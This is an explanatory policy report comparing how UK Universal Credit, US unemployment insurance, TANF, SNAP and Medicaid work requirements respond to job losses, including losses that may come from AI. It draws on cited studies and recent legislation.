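The taper was 63 percent in 2020 and has been 55 percent since late 2021. Parents and people with certain health conditions can earn a set amount before it applies. In April 2020 a single person aged 25 or over with no rent to pay got about £410 a month. With £500 of take-home pay, the same person received 410 − 0.63 × 500 = £95, for a total income of £595.

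Employers report wages to the tax authority each payday, and the Department for Work and Pensions uses that data to work out the next Universal Credit payment. In one example, a claimant's pay drops from £500 to £200 and the payment rises from £95 to £284 without a new claim, covering 63 percent of the lost pay.

People with more than £16,000 in savings get no Universal Credit. For those with between £6,000 and £16,000, the department deducts £4.35 a month for every £250 above £6,000, so a person with £10,000 loses about £70 a month. A partner's income also reduces the payment. In 2020, a childless couple with no rent lost the whole payment once one partner took home more than about £943 a month.

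New Universal Credit claimants wait five weeks for their first payment, because the department assesses a full month of income and then takes up to a week to pay. Final wages from the old job can reduce that first payment, sometimes to zero. People who cannot wait can get an advance, but they must repay it from later payments.

In the second half of March 2020 about 950,000 people applied for Universal Credit, compared with roughly 100,000 in a normal two weeks. The number of people receiving it rose from 3 million in March to more than 5 million by early summer. Phone lines jammed and the online identity service had long queues, but the payment system kept working. The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, found that the Department for Work and Pensions paid 90 percent of new claims in full and on time in February 2020, up from 55 percent in January 2017. The department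 kept the rate at around 90 percent during the surge.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions handled the surge in Universal Credit claims partly by moving thousands of staff to new claims and relaxing its checks. It stopped seeing applicants in person, accepted some information without proof, and suspended the requirement to look for work until July. Overpayments rose from 9.4 percent of Universal Credit spending in 2019–20 to 14.5 percent, or £5.5 billion, in 2020–21. Most of the £5.5 billion was due to fraud, and the rest to honest error. At the 2019–20 rate, overpayments would have been about £3.6 billion, so the relaxed checks and everything else that changed that year added at most about £1.9 billion.

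### Why Britain paid more reliably

Universal Credit coped partly because Britain had a smaller surge in claims than the US. The British government paid employers to keep idle workers on their payrolls, covering 80 percent of wages up to £2,500 a month. This furlough scheme supported almost 9 million jobs at its peak in May 2020, and most of those workers never needed Universal Credit. Applications for Universal Credit rose to about 9.5 times their normal level, while US unemployment claims peaked at 31 times normal. Nobody knows how Universal Credit would have handled a surge that large.

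"On time" also means something different in each country. British claimants who were paid on time had waited five weeks. In June 2020, about half of the Americans receiving a first payment had waited three weeks or less, and they usually received far more money than British claimants.

Still, some features of Universal Credit clearly helped. It already covered the self-employed, so Britain did not have to create a separate program for them. It is based on current income, which employers report every payday, and staff don't have to reconstruct a wage history or ask a former employer why the job ended. Because there is one national system, the government could announce a £20 weekly increase on March 20 and start paying it on April 6. In the United States, 53 state and territorial agencies each had to program the changes Congress made.

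A comparison within Britain suggests that software mattered a good deal. When the department raised Universal Credit by £20, it did not raise the older benefits it also ran, and ministers said that changing the computer systems for those benefits would take months.

National financing also helped, since no local fund could run out of money. But neither country managed to pay quickly without large losses to fraud. The US estimate of 11 to 15 percent is close to the British overpayment rate of 14.5 percent, though they measure slightly different things. The wage data prevented some false claims in Britain but could not detect hidden savings, an undeclared partner or understated income from self-employment.

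### When the jobs do not return

Most people who lost work in the spring of 2020 could expect to be employable again once the pandemic eased. If job losses were lasting, eligibility rules would matter more than processing speed, and unemployment insurance and Universal Credit exclude different people.

| Person without work | US unemployment insurance, ordinary rules | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|
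| Laid-off employee with savings of $20,000 or £20,000 | Pays | Pays nothing |
| Laid-off employee with a well-paid partner | Pays | Pays little or nothing |
| New graduate who has never had a job | Pays nothing | Pays, at a lower rate under age 25 |
| Self-employed person with no customers | Usually pays nothing | Pays, but may assume some earnings |
| Former employee still jobless after a year | Pays nothing | Pays |

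US unemployment insurance protects established workers for a short time, while Universal Credit protects people for as long as they are poor. If AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs, as ADP payroll records suggest so far, new graduates are the most important case.

Many people who might be eligible for benefits don't apply. Equitable Growth cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022. Some would not have qualified because they had quit or had worked too little, but confusing rules and a complicated application deterred others. In Britain, the Welfare at a Social Distance project estimated that about half a million people who were eligible for Universal Credit early in the pandemic did not claim it.

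Neither system gives permanently jobless workers anything near their old wage. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, many Americans used up their unemployment benefits before they found work. Their household income and spending then fell sharply unless they could move to another program, such as food aid, cash welfare or disability insurance. A British worker who had taken home £2,000 a month in 2020 could stay on Universal Credit indefinitely, but would receive only about a fifth of that income, plus any help with rent. Payments for ill health are higher, which gives people a reason to apply for them.

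Both programs normally require claimants to look for work. Britain suspended that rule for about three months in 2020, when employers had few jobs to offer. If jobs stayed scarce for years, officials would have to decide whether to drop the rule permanently.

### Do longer benefits slow the search for work?

Former senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon think the larger danger is that people will stop looking for work. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they warn that safety nets have failed before and could idle millions of workers. The worry is reasonable, because a person with 52 weeks of benefits has less need to accept the first job offer than a person with 12. Economists have long treated this as the main drawback of unemployment insurance.

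In the standard formula, named after the economists Martin Baily and Raj Chetty, the best replacement rate balances the value of steadier spending against the cost of slower job search. Landais, Michaillat and Saez (2018), in *A Macroeconomic Approach to Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, added a correction. In outline:

best replacement rate = Baily–Chetty rate + (effect of benefits on tightness × value of a tighter labor market)

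Labor market tightness is the number of vacancies relative to the amount of job search. It is too low in a slump, so raising it is valuable. Whether unemployment benefits raise it depends on why jobs are hard to find.

Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs, and half of them get a longer benefit and search half as hard. Employers still fill all 20 jobs, but about 13 go to the 50 people without the longer benefit and about 7 to the 50 with it. A study comparing the two groups would find that the longer benefit halves a person's chance of getting a job. That estimate would be correct for individuals, even though total employment has not changed. Kroft and colleagues found the same difference between individual and market-wide responses for in-work credits.

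Benefits can also reduce labor market tightness, because employers may create fewer jobs if benefits allow workers to hold out for higher pay. Landais and colleagues concluded from US evidence that competition for jobs matters more than this effect, and that benefits should therefore be more generous in slumps than in booms.

Economists disagree about how much extended benefits reduce hiring. Hagedorn, Karahan and colleagues argued in 2013 that longer benefits accounted for much of the persistent unemployment after the financial crisis. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019) corrected for errors in the state unemployment figures and found that extending benefits from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

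Montana announced in May 2021 that it would end the pandemic programs early, and about half the states did the same. Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021) followed people who had been receiving benefits in late April. By early August, the early cutoff had reduced the share on benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share in work by 4.4 points. The average person lost $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings. Some people took jobs because the benefits stopped, but most did not. Employers had record numbers of vacancies at the time, and the gain in employment would probably be even smaller if vacancies were scarce.

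The argument is less secure if jobs are scarce because of AI. Employers who can buy software to do the work may react more strongly to higher wage demands than employers did in 2009. The effect on job creation could then outweigh the easing of competition.

### Repairing the old program or adding a new one

In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Senate Democrats released a draft of the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026). It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to replace at least 75 percent of wages in the worker's best quarter, up to the state's maximum. That maximum could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have to comply by January 2028.

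The Florida worker who had earned $3,200 a month would then get about $554 a week, or $14,400 over 26 weeks, compared with $3,300 today. The draft would also require states to ignore part-time earnings of up to one-third of the weekly benefit. If this worker took a part-time job paying $800 a month, about $185 a week, they would keep the full benefit as long as they looked for more hours. Their pay and benefit together would equal their old wage until the benefit ran out.

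*Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a bill that would let unemployment benefits run for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. The federal government would pay the whole cost of extended benefits, which it now usually shares with the states. Both changes would take effect without a new vote in Congress, which would avoid the lapses of 2020.

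The bill creates a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the regular program, which the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) describes as a way to ensure that no one is left out, including gig workers. This may matter more than the higher replacement rate, because it would give a benefit to at least some people with little or no wage record. A separate Wyden bill would fund help for workers by taxing data center operators, so the funding would not shrink along with payrolls.

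Blake noted in October that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled committee. Democrats won both houses of Congress the following month, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, so they will control the committee from January. They will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, and it would still need the president's signature.

The draft is mostly a general reform, but it includes a program called Transition Wages for workers displaced by AI. Blake reports that they could receive up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. The main objection to any program limited to AI job losses is that somebody would have to decide which workers qualify.

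Martha Gimbel of Yale's Budget Lab makes that objection in The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. Forecasts about particular occupations have often been wrong. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist, and a government acting on this would have spent money on a profession that is still in demand. Unemployment insurance covers laid-off workers in every industry, whatever the cause. Evermore adds an administrative reason from 2020: a new program built on top of weak state systems has their faults as well as its own.

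The closest precedent, Trade Adjustment Assistance, supports them. The program began in 1962 and offered extra help to workers who could show that they had lost their jobs because of imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the program failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Proving that AI was the cause would probably be harder, because a firm that adopts AI may hire fewer people without dismissing any workers who could be certified.

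Supporters of a separate program point out that unemployment insurance has flaws that better software won't fix. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* notes that many freelancers and gig workers don't pay into the system and can't expect benefits from it, and that caps on employer contributions let firms with many layoffs avoid part of the cost. Congress could fix both problems within unemployment insurance by widening eligibility and raising the caps.

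Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes a new form of protection against disruption from AI. Transition insurance makes most sense if there is other work to move to. In 2001 Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance, which would have paid displaced workers half the difference between their old and new pay, up to $10,000 a year, for up to two years. A worker whose pay fell from $3,200 to $800 a month would have received the capped amount, $833 a month. This would have helped a great deal with falling pay, which unemployment insurance mostly doesn't cover, but a worker who found no new job would have received nothing.

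In a comment on Gimbel's article, a reader argues that a six-month limit and a weekly search requirement make no sense if no jobs are left. But if Congress removes both, people who were employed when the jobs disappeared keep a benefit for life, while students who had not yet started work get none. Covering the students too turns unemployment insurance into a basic income. This reasoning holds if work disappears almost entirely, but it is weaker for the milder losses that most forecasters expect, where a time limit still separates people between jobs from people who need long-term support.

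Some lawmakers would rather pay for jobs than benefits. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) reports on a Senate bill aimed at the 2 million Americans who are long-term unemployed. Edwards (2026) likes the idea of letting workers choose public employment over benefits, but thinks health insurance is the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment program. Workers who lose employer coverage can keep it only by paying the employer's share of the premium as well as their own, which could take much of even a generous weekly benefit.

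## US cash welfare and food stamps from the Great Recession to 2026

When unemployment benefits run out, a jobless American family with children can turn to TANF for cash and to SNAP for food. Both pay the most to families with no earnings, so both should grow in a recession. The Great Recession began in December 2007 and pushed unemployment from 5 percent to about 10 percent. SNAP grew from about 26 million people in 2007 to about 45 million in 2011, while TANF grew little and remained small. One important difference between the programs was who paid when another family qualified.

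### Who pays for one more family

Until 1996 the cash program was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). The federal government paid a share of whatever each state spent on benefits, from half in richer states to almost 80 percent in the poorest. Congress then replaced AFDC with TANF and gave each state a block grant based on its federal funding in the early to mid-1990s. The grants total about $16.5 billion a year. Congress has never adjusted them for inflation, so they now buy about half as much as they did in 1997.

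A state that has already committed its block grant pays the full cost of each new family. When a family leaves, the state can spend the full saving on child care or other services. The work rules give states another reason to keep caseloads low. A state can lose part of its grant if too few adult recipients are in work activities, but the target is lower for states whose caseloads have fallen. Some states can therefore meet it without helping more people find jobs.

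SNAP has open-ended funding. The federal government has paid for all benefits, however many people qualify, and states have paid half the cost of running the program.

| Program | Federal share of additional benefits | State's cost for $500 of additional benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AFDC, until 1996 | 50 to almost 80 percent | About $110 to $250 |
| TANF, once the grant is committed | None | $500 |
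| SNAP, until September 2027 | All | None |
| SNAP, from October 2027, in a state with a high error rate | 85 percent | $75 |

Nearly all states have to balance their budgets, and their tax revenue falls in a recession. More families therefore need TANF just when states are least able to pay for it. Congress created a small contingency fund for recessions and added a temporary emergency fund of up to $5 billion in 2009.

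### How the two programs responded

Bitler and Hoynes (2016), in *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, used state records from 1980 to 2012 to measure how each program responded to unemployment. They compared states using the same method that they and Kuka used for the EITC, and estimated the response separately for the 1980s, 1990–2006 and 2007–2012. The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment, with percentages relative to each program's 1980–2012 average.

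| Outcome | 1980s | 2007–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| AFDC or TANF caseload | +7.5% | +0.1% |
| AFDC or TANF cash spending | +8.9% | −8.9% |
| Food stamp caseload | +2.2% | +3.8% |
| Food stamp spending | +3.7% | +6.2% |
| People on unemployment insurance | +12.8% | +18.1% |

The cash program, TANF, had stopped responding to unemployment. Its spending seems to have fallen more where unemployment rose more, though that estimate is only marginally significant. In 2010, TANF paid cash to 1.9 million families, while 19.3 million households received food stamps.

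The estimate for food stamp caseloads in 2007–2012 is too imprecise to rule out zero, possibly because the method relies on differences between states and caseloads rose almost everywhere. The evidence is stronger when Bitler and Hoynes measure the downturn by the share of people with jobs. They also cite Ganong and Liebman, who attributed almost all of the caseload growth after 2007 to local labor markets.

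The difference between the programs affected the poorest families most. Bitler and Hoynes looked at people under 65 in deep poverty, those whose household income after taxes and benefits was less than half the poverty line (about $11,600 a year for a family of four in 2012). A one-point rise in unemployment increased the share of people in deep poverty by 0.12 percentage points in the 1980s and by 0.21 points in 2007–2012. Unemployment rose by five points between 2007 and 2010, so by a rough calculation, the larger effect would have put about 1.1 million more people in deep poverty than the 1980s pattern would have. The difference between the two periods is significant only at the 9 percent level.

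People nearer the poverty line did better. The poverty rate measured by cash income before taxes rose from 11.0 to 13.7 percent between 2007 and 2010. It rose only from 9.1 to 9.8 percent when taxes, food stamps and other noncash benefits were included.

It is hard to say how much of TANF's failure to respond was due to the block grant, because Congress introduced the grant, the work requirements and a five-year lifetime limit on benefits in the same law. The 7.7 percent rise in TANF caseloads that Bitler, Hoynes and Kuka found also came mostly from years when the block grant was already in place. One possible explanation for the failure is that states kept the savings when caseloads fell along with unemployment in the late 1990s, but would have had to pay for a later rise.

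### The case for the 1996 reform

AFDC gave parents little financial incentive to take a job. It cut benefits by 67 cents to a dollar for each dollar a recipient earned, so the participation tax rate on a low-paid job could approach 100 percent once payroll tax and commuting costs were included. It also mainly served single parents, and critics argued that this discouraged marriage. Supporters of the reform wanted a program that helped families briefly and expected parents to work.

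The following years looked like a success. The share of single mothers with a job rose from roughly 60 percent in the early 1990s to about 75 percent in 2000. The number of families on cash welfare fell from about 5 million to just over 2 million, and poverty also fell sharply.

Economists still disagree about how much of this the reform caused. Congress had greatly expanded the EITC in 1993, and unemployment fell to 4 percent by 2000, so single mothers had more to gain from a job and a better chance of finding one. Studies generally found that the welfare work rules raised employment but reduced total income, because many families left the program without finding work.

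The employment gains are a good argument for the reform in an economy with plenty of jobs, but they are weak evidence of what work rules would do where employers are cutting jobs. The deep poverty figures suggest that the reform badly hurt families who could not find work.

### SNAP's three-month limit

SNAP's three-month limit on benefits for some childless adults also dates from 1996. It applies to those who don't spend at least 80 hours a month working, training or doing approved community service. People with a disability or another health condition that prevents work are exempt. The limit covered people aged 18 to 49 until 2023, when Congress raised the upper age to 54.

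Congress passed laws suspending the limit nationwide in 2009 and again in 2020, which is partly why long-term jobless adults could get food stamps in both recessions. Between recessions, states could ask the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) to waive the limit in areas with high unemployment or too few jobs.

The best evidence on the limit comes from Virginia, which suspended it in 2009 and reinstated it in October 2013. Gray, Leive and colleagues, in *Employed in a SNAP* (working paper 2021, published 2023), linked the state's SNAP records to the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. The limit applied only to people under 50 at the time, so they could compare people on either side of that birthday:

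outcome = α + β × (under 50) + age trend on each side of 50 + controls + error

Here β is the effect of the limit. People just under and just over 50 should be similar in most other ways, so a jump at 50 is probably due to the limit. The researchers left out people who would turn 50 during the 18-month follow-up. As a check, they ran the same comparison for 2011 to 2013, when nobody faced the limit, and found no jump.

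Among people already on SNAP when the limit returned, 63 percent of those just over age 50 were still receiving it 18 months later, compared with 40 percent of those just under 50. Counting new applicants as well, the limit reduced participation by 53 percent.

The limit had little or no effect on employment. About 27 percent of the people just over 50 had a job, and the estimated effect was an increase of 1 percentage point (95 percent interval, about -1.5 to 3.5). Average earnings did not rise detectably either, and Gray and colleagues could rule out a gain of more than $28 a month. A typical person who left SNAP without finding more work lost $189 a month, about two-thirds of their household's gross income. Averaged over everyone in the group, including those who stayed on SNAP, the loss was about $44 a month.

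There were signs that after 24 months, monthly earnings were $275 to $500 higher among people who already earned close to what 80 hours at the minimum wage would pay. This might mean the limit pushes some part-time workers to find more hours, but the pattern was absent six months earlier and the data end soon afterward.

The limit removed many people who were badly off. It reduced the share of homeless recipients who stayed on SNAP by 56 percent, compared with 36 percent for other recipients. People who had no earnings before the limit returned were also more likely to leave SNAP than people who had some.

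Other studies of the same age cutoff used household surveys and found that the limit reduced participation by only 10 to 15 percent. One found a small rise in employment. Some supporters of work requirements argue that flaws in the survey data hide larger employment gains. The main flaws are that surveys can miss up to 40 percent of SNAP recipients and include many people who would never apply. The Virginia records avoid both problems and still show no clear gain in employment.

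The study covers only Virginia. Participation fell by a similar proportion at every age from 20 to 49, so the result is not limited to people near 50, who may find it harder than younger adults to get a job. Unemployment in the areas studied was only about 6 percent, so a severe shortage of jobs does not explain the result. The same rule seems unlikely to put more people into work if employers have fewer openings.

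### Wider limits and fewer waivers

In the 2025 budget law, Congress extended SNAP's three-month limit to adults up to age 64 and to parents whose children are all 14 or older. It ended the exemptions for veterans, homeless people and young adults who had aged out of foster care, and added an exemption for American Indians. A laid-off parent with a younger child can still receive SNAP for as long as the family qualifies.

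Congress also removed the waiver for areas with too few jobs. To qualify for a waiver, an area outside Alaska and Hawaii now needs an unemployment rate above 10 percent, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). Alaska and Hawaii can qualify at one and a half times the national rate.

Few places have unemployment that high in ordinary times. Before the change, three whole states and parts of 25 others had waivers, according to Ballotpedia's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program work requirements*. USDA moved to end them early, in November 2025, but reversed that decision after a legal challenge (Ballotpedia, 2026). The limit will not return in some places until 2027.

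The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Effects of Public Law 119-21 on Participation and Benefits* (2025) estimates that all these changes will reduce the number of people receiving SNAP by 2.4 million in an average month through 2034. About 1 million of them are adults within the old age limits who would otherwise have had a waiver, compared with 800,000 older adults who lose benefits because of the higher age limit.

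#### A county with 9 percent unemployment

Suppose a county has a labor force of 50,000 and 4,500 of them are unemployed, a rate of 9 percent. The national rate is 4 percent, and both rates have been steady for two years.

Under the old rules, the county would miss the 10 percent test but could qualify as an area with too few jobs. One way to qualify was to have a two-year average unemployment rate at least 20 percent above the national average. The county would be well above that threshold, which is 4.8 percent here. The state could waive the limit for a year and then apply again.

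Under the new rules, the county does not qualify for a waiver. If its labor force stayed the same size, at least 501 more people would have to become unemployed for it to qualify. A single adult with no income who can't meet the work requirement gets $918 in three years, compared with $11,016 at current rates if the county had a waiver throughout.

The test also works badly when people give up looking for work. If 600 of the county's unemployed stop searching, the unemployment rate falls to 3,900 ÷ 49,400, or 7.9 percent, and the county moves further from a waiver even though nobody has found a job. The old regulations let states support a waiver request with evidence of a low and falling share of adults in work, or of a lack of jobs in declining occupations or industries. A state would probably have such evidence if AI permanently reduced demand for certain workers.

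A fixed threshold of 10 percent is high even for a national recession. US unemployment averaged 9.6 percent in 2010, so a county with exactly that rate would not qualify under today's rule, although many counties were above 10 percent that year.

USDA discourages states from seeking any waivers, arguing that people in areas with high unemployment can meet the requirement in other ways, such as volunteering or training. Some can, but only if local organizations have enough places and recipients can document their hours.

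### Moving costs to the states

The 2025 law also shifts some of SNAP's costs to the states. Since October 2026 they have had to pay 75 percent of administrative costs, up from 50 percent. From October 2027 many will also pay part of the benefits, depending on their payment error rate, which measures how much they overpay and underpay. States with an error rate below 6 percent will pay none of the benefits. The others will pay 5, 10 or 15 percent, with the highest share starting at an error rate of 10 percent.

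A state that distributes $2 billion in SNAP benefits a year and has a 10 percent error rate would owe $300 million. If a recession raised benefits to $3 billion, it would owe $450 million, just as its own tax revenue was falling. The additional $150 million is still much less than the state would pay for the same increase under a block grant. But the state would have a financial reason to limit enrollment, which it did not have in 2008.

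States can reduce their payment error rates by training staff and improving software, but also by asking applicants for more documents and turning away people with complicated cases, such as workers whose hours change every week. Wrongly refusing a household does not add to the rate, because there is no payment to measure.

One part of the law rewards states for high error rates. A state can delay paying its share for up to two years if its error rate in 2025 or 2026 was above about 13.3 percent, but a state with a rate of 12 percent gets no delay on that basis.

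The Congressional Budget Office expected states to respond in different ways, with some reducing benefits or leaving SNAP. It estimated that these responses would reduce or eliminate benefits for about 300,000 people in an average month from 2028 to 2034. It did not predict any effect before 2028.

### Falling participation without a jobs boom

SNAP participation fell from about 41.4 million people in August 2025 to about 35.8 million in August 2026, while unemployment stayed near 4 percent. The last comparable fall came after the 1996 law, when participation dropped 9.4 percent in six months, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the 2025 cuts.

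About as many people receive SNAP now as in July 2009, when unemployment was above 9 percent. This does not prove that too few people receive it today. Only about 26 million people received SNAP in 2007, when unemployment was 4.6 percent, and supporters of the cuts can reasonably ask why over 40 million did in 2025, when the labor market was similar. One reason is that the government made SNAP easier to claim in the 2000s, partly by relaxing asset tests.

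SNAP participation fell faster than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast. In February 2026 the office predicted an average of 39.3 million participants for the fiscal year, 2.8 million fewer than the year before. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) puts the likely average at 37.6 million, a fall of about 4.5 million. SNAP spending fell by nearly $11 billion, compared with a forecast of about $6 billion. By May, participation was about as low as the budget office had expected for 2030.

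Higher earnings are unlikely to explain a 13 percent fall in SNAP enrollment in one year, because unemployment barely changed and average wages have recently risen more slowly than prices. Some families surely did leave because they earned more, as some supporters of the law hope. ABC News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) quotes Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who said it would be a step forward if recipients were leaving for work. Florida's welfare department credited its own efforts to make families self-sufficient.

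A USDA spokesperson told Newsweek that no single policy explains the decline in SNAP participation and that it had begun in several states before the law passed (Castro, 2026, *Millions of children lose SNAP benefits as Medicaid changes loom*). National participation peaked at 43.3 million in October 2024, but the decline accelerated, from about 160,000 people a month until May 2025 to about 470,000 a month over the following year.

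The spokesperson also said that SNAP is still an entitlement and that every eligible family receives it. Eligible families have a legal right to benefits, but they can lose them by missing a deadline or failing to produce a document. Castro describes a home care worker who lost a week of work when her client was hospitalized. She fell short of the required hours and lost her food aid along with her wages.

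The wider work requirement explains part of the decline, but probably not all of it. About 2 million of the people who left SNAP were children, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Children are exempt from the three-month limit and can normally stay on SNAP when a parent reaches it. A fall this large among children suggests that whole households are leaving, whether because of paperwork, higher income or a decision not to apply.

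The Center thinks the most likely reason for the unexpectedly large decline is that states are already preparing for the cost shift by asking for more paperwork. Differences between states give this some support. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026) shows that between May 2025 and May 2026, participating households fell by 49.6 percent in Arizona and 5.3 percent in California, and rose by 3.4 percent in Alaska. National eligibility rules alone would not produce such different results, so state administration must matter a good deal. But Arizona's agency was also struggling to keep up with the changes, and nobody has yet separated the effect of deliberate tightening from that of overload.

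Congress has considered delaying the cost shift, and the Center wants Congress to give every state the two-year delay that some will already get. A delay would give states less reason to restrict enrollment for now. It would not restore the old waivers, so a long-term jobless adult in the county with 9 percent unemployment would still lose SNAP after three months.

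## Medicaid work requirements in Arkansas, Georgia and Nebraska

A jobless adult who has used up three months of SNAP can still get Medicaid in the 40 states that expanded it, and in the District of Columbia. The 2025 budget law also attaches a work requirement to that coverage. From 2027, most adults in the expansion group will have to show 80 hours a month of work, study or volunteering, or prove that they are exempt. Arkansas, Georgia and Nebraska have already tried similar rules. Their results help show how many people lose a benefit because they don't meet its conditions and how many because they can't get through the paperwork, a question that the fall in SNAP participation left open.

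### What it costs to claim

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of claiming benefits into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a program exists and whether one qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, phone queues and trips to an office. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the feeling of being controlled by someone else. Herd and Moynihan argue that politicians often impose these burdens deliberately, because a harder form can shrink a program without a vote to cut it.

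Proving that they work is harder for some people than for others. An office worker can upload a pay stub in minutes, while someone who cleans houses for cash may have to ask several clients for letters. Illness, weak reading skills and an unreliable phone all make a form harder to complete, and they are common among the people means-tested programs are meant to help.

An older economic argument is more favorable to hurdles. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser pointed out in 1982 that a government often can't observe who is truly in need, and that an "ordeal" such as a long wait can sort applicants. A person applies if

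value of the benefit to that person > cost of applying

Suppose a benefit is worth $300 to a poor person and $60 to a better-off one, and the time and trouble of applying are as bad for each of them as losing $100. Only the poor person applies, and the government saves money. But if the poor person is also ill, and the effort of applying is as bad for them as losing $400, neither applies.

In an Indonesian experiment, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016) found that a cash program reached poorer people when households had to apply than when officials screened everyone automatically. Making it harder to apply didn't improve the targeting further. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 older Pennsylvanians who seemed eligible for SNAP but weren't enrolled. Within nine months, 6 percent of those left alone had enrolled, compared with 11 percent of those who got a letter and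 18 percent of those who also got help with the form. The extra enrollees were less poor on average than the people who had enrolled unaided, which fits the ordeal argument that application hurdles mainly deter people who need aid less.

Deshpande and Li (2019) found the opposite when the US government closed local Social Security offices. Disability applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10 percent, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent. The closings therefore kept out a larger share of the people who would have qualified than of those who wouldn't.

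Administrative hurdles seem to work best when they deter people with other options. Requiring proof of work hours for Medicaid is poorly suited to this, because the income limit has already excluded most people with other options. The remaining enrollees differ more in health, schooling and how regular their jobs are, which all affect how well they cope with forms.

### Proving 80 hours

The requirement applies to adults aged 19 to 64 in the expansion group, which is open to single people with incomes up to $22,025 in 2026, according to Families USA's *Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement Chart* (2026). It also applies to some adults in Georgia and Wisconsin, which offer similar coverage without having expanded Medicaid.

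The state first checks records it already has, such as wage reports, SNAP files and medical claims. Earnings of $580 in a month meet the work requirement, since that equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. If the records show that an enrollee meets the requirement or is exempt, the enrollee doesn't have to send anything.

If they don't, the state must send a notice, and the person has 30 days to respond (The Washington Times, 2026). The person can document hours of work, volunteering or an approved work program, or enrollment in school at least half-time. *MAC Meeting Slides* (2026), from Nebraska's health department, gives the example of combining 40 hours of volunteering with 40 in a work program.

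The person can instead claim an exemption. Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements*, a guide from an advocacy group that opposes the rules, lists exemptions for parents of children under 14, pregnant women, people in drug treatment and the "medically frail", among others. People who already meet the work rules of SNAP or TANF can also be exempt.

Enrollees who don't supply the proof in time lose coverage, and applicants who don't are denied. Both can appeal at a hearing, and enrollees who appeal before the termination date can usually keep coverage until the decision. The law also bars people who fail the work requirement from getting subsidized marketplace coverage, the usual replacement for Medicaid.

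For someone with no job, Medicaid eligibility depends heavily on which month the state examines. Nebraska looks at the month before an application. At renewal it accepts any one month since the previous renewal, but renewals will go from yearly to twice a year in 2027. The table applies these rules to people without work who live outside any area with a special exception.

| Person in Nebraska | Result |
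|---|---|
| Jobless parent of a 10-year-old | Exempt |
| Full-time worker laid off on March 31 who applies in April | Qualifies because of the hours worked in March |
| The same worker, applying in June | Needs 80 hours of another activity, half-time study or an exemption for May |
| Enrollee laid off on March 31, 2027, with renewals at the end of June and December | Passes in June, but needs another activity or an exemption by December |
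| Person who looks for work alone, full-time | Fails, because job search alone does not count |
| Person too ill to work | Exempt, if the state's records show it or the person claims it |

The laid-off worker who waits until June to apply may have waited only because they could live on savings for two months. Nebraska's rules give established enrollees more time than that, but not enough to cover lasting joblessness.

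People who cannot get hired and are not exempt or in school can meet the work requirement mainly by volunteering. They need about 18 hours a week, and a charity has to find the work and confirm the hours. If 1,000 people in one county needed places, its charities would have to organize 80,000 hours a month, about as much as 460 full-time employees work. Some counties could manage that for a few months, but most seem unlikely to sustain it for years.

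### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas was the first state to remove people from Medicaid for failing a work requirement. In June 2018 it began applying a monthly 80-hour requirement to adults aged 30 to 49. Anyone who fell short in three months of a calendar year lost coverage until the next January. At first people had to report their hours on a website that closed overnight, and the state didn't add phone reporting until December.

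By the end of 2018, Arkansas had removed 18,164 people from Medicaid, almost a quarter of those subject to its work requirement. A federal judge halted the requirement in March 2019.

Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) surveyed about 6,000 low-income adults by telephone in Arkansas and three other states in 2016 and late 2018. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the group targeted by the work requirement, with other age groups in the state and with adults in the other three states. The uninsured share of the target group rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent, while employment did not rise relative to the comparison groups. More than 95 percent of the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt, and about a third had heard nothing about it.

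Most of the people who lost coverage were probably entitled to keep it. The rule removed nearly a quarter of the people subject to it, though fewer than 5 percent appeared to be out of compliance in the survey. The survey and the state's count don't cover exactly the same people, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The lack of a measured employment effect is weak evidence that the rule had none. Even if half of a noncompliant 5 percent had found jobs, employment would have risen by only 2.5 percentage points, which a survey of this size could easily miss. But such a small noncompliant group also means that the rule had very few people to move into work.

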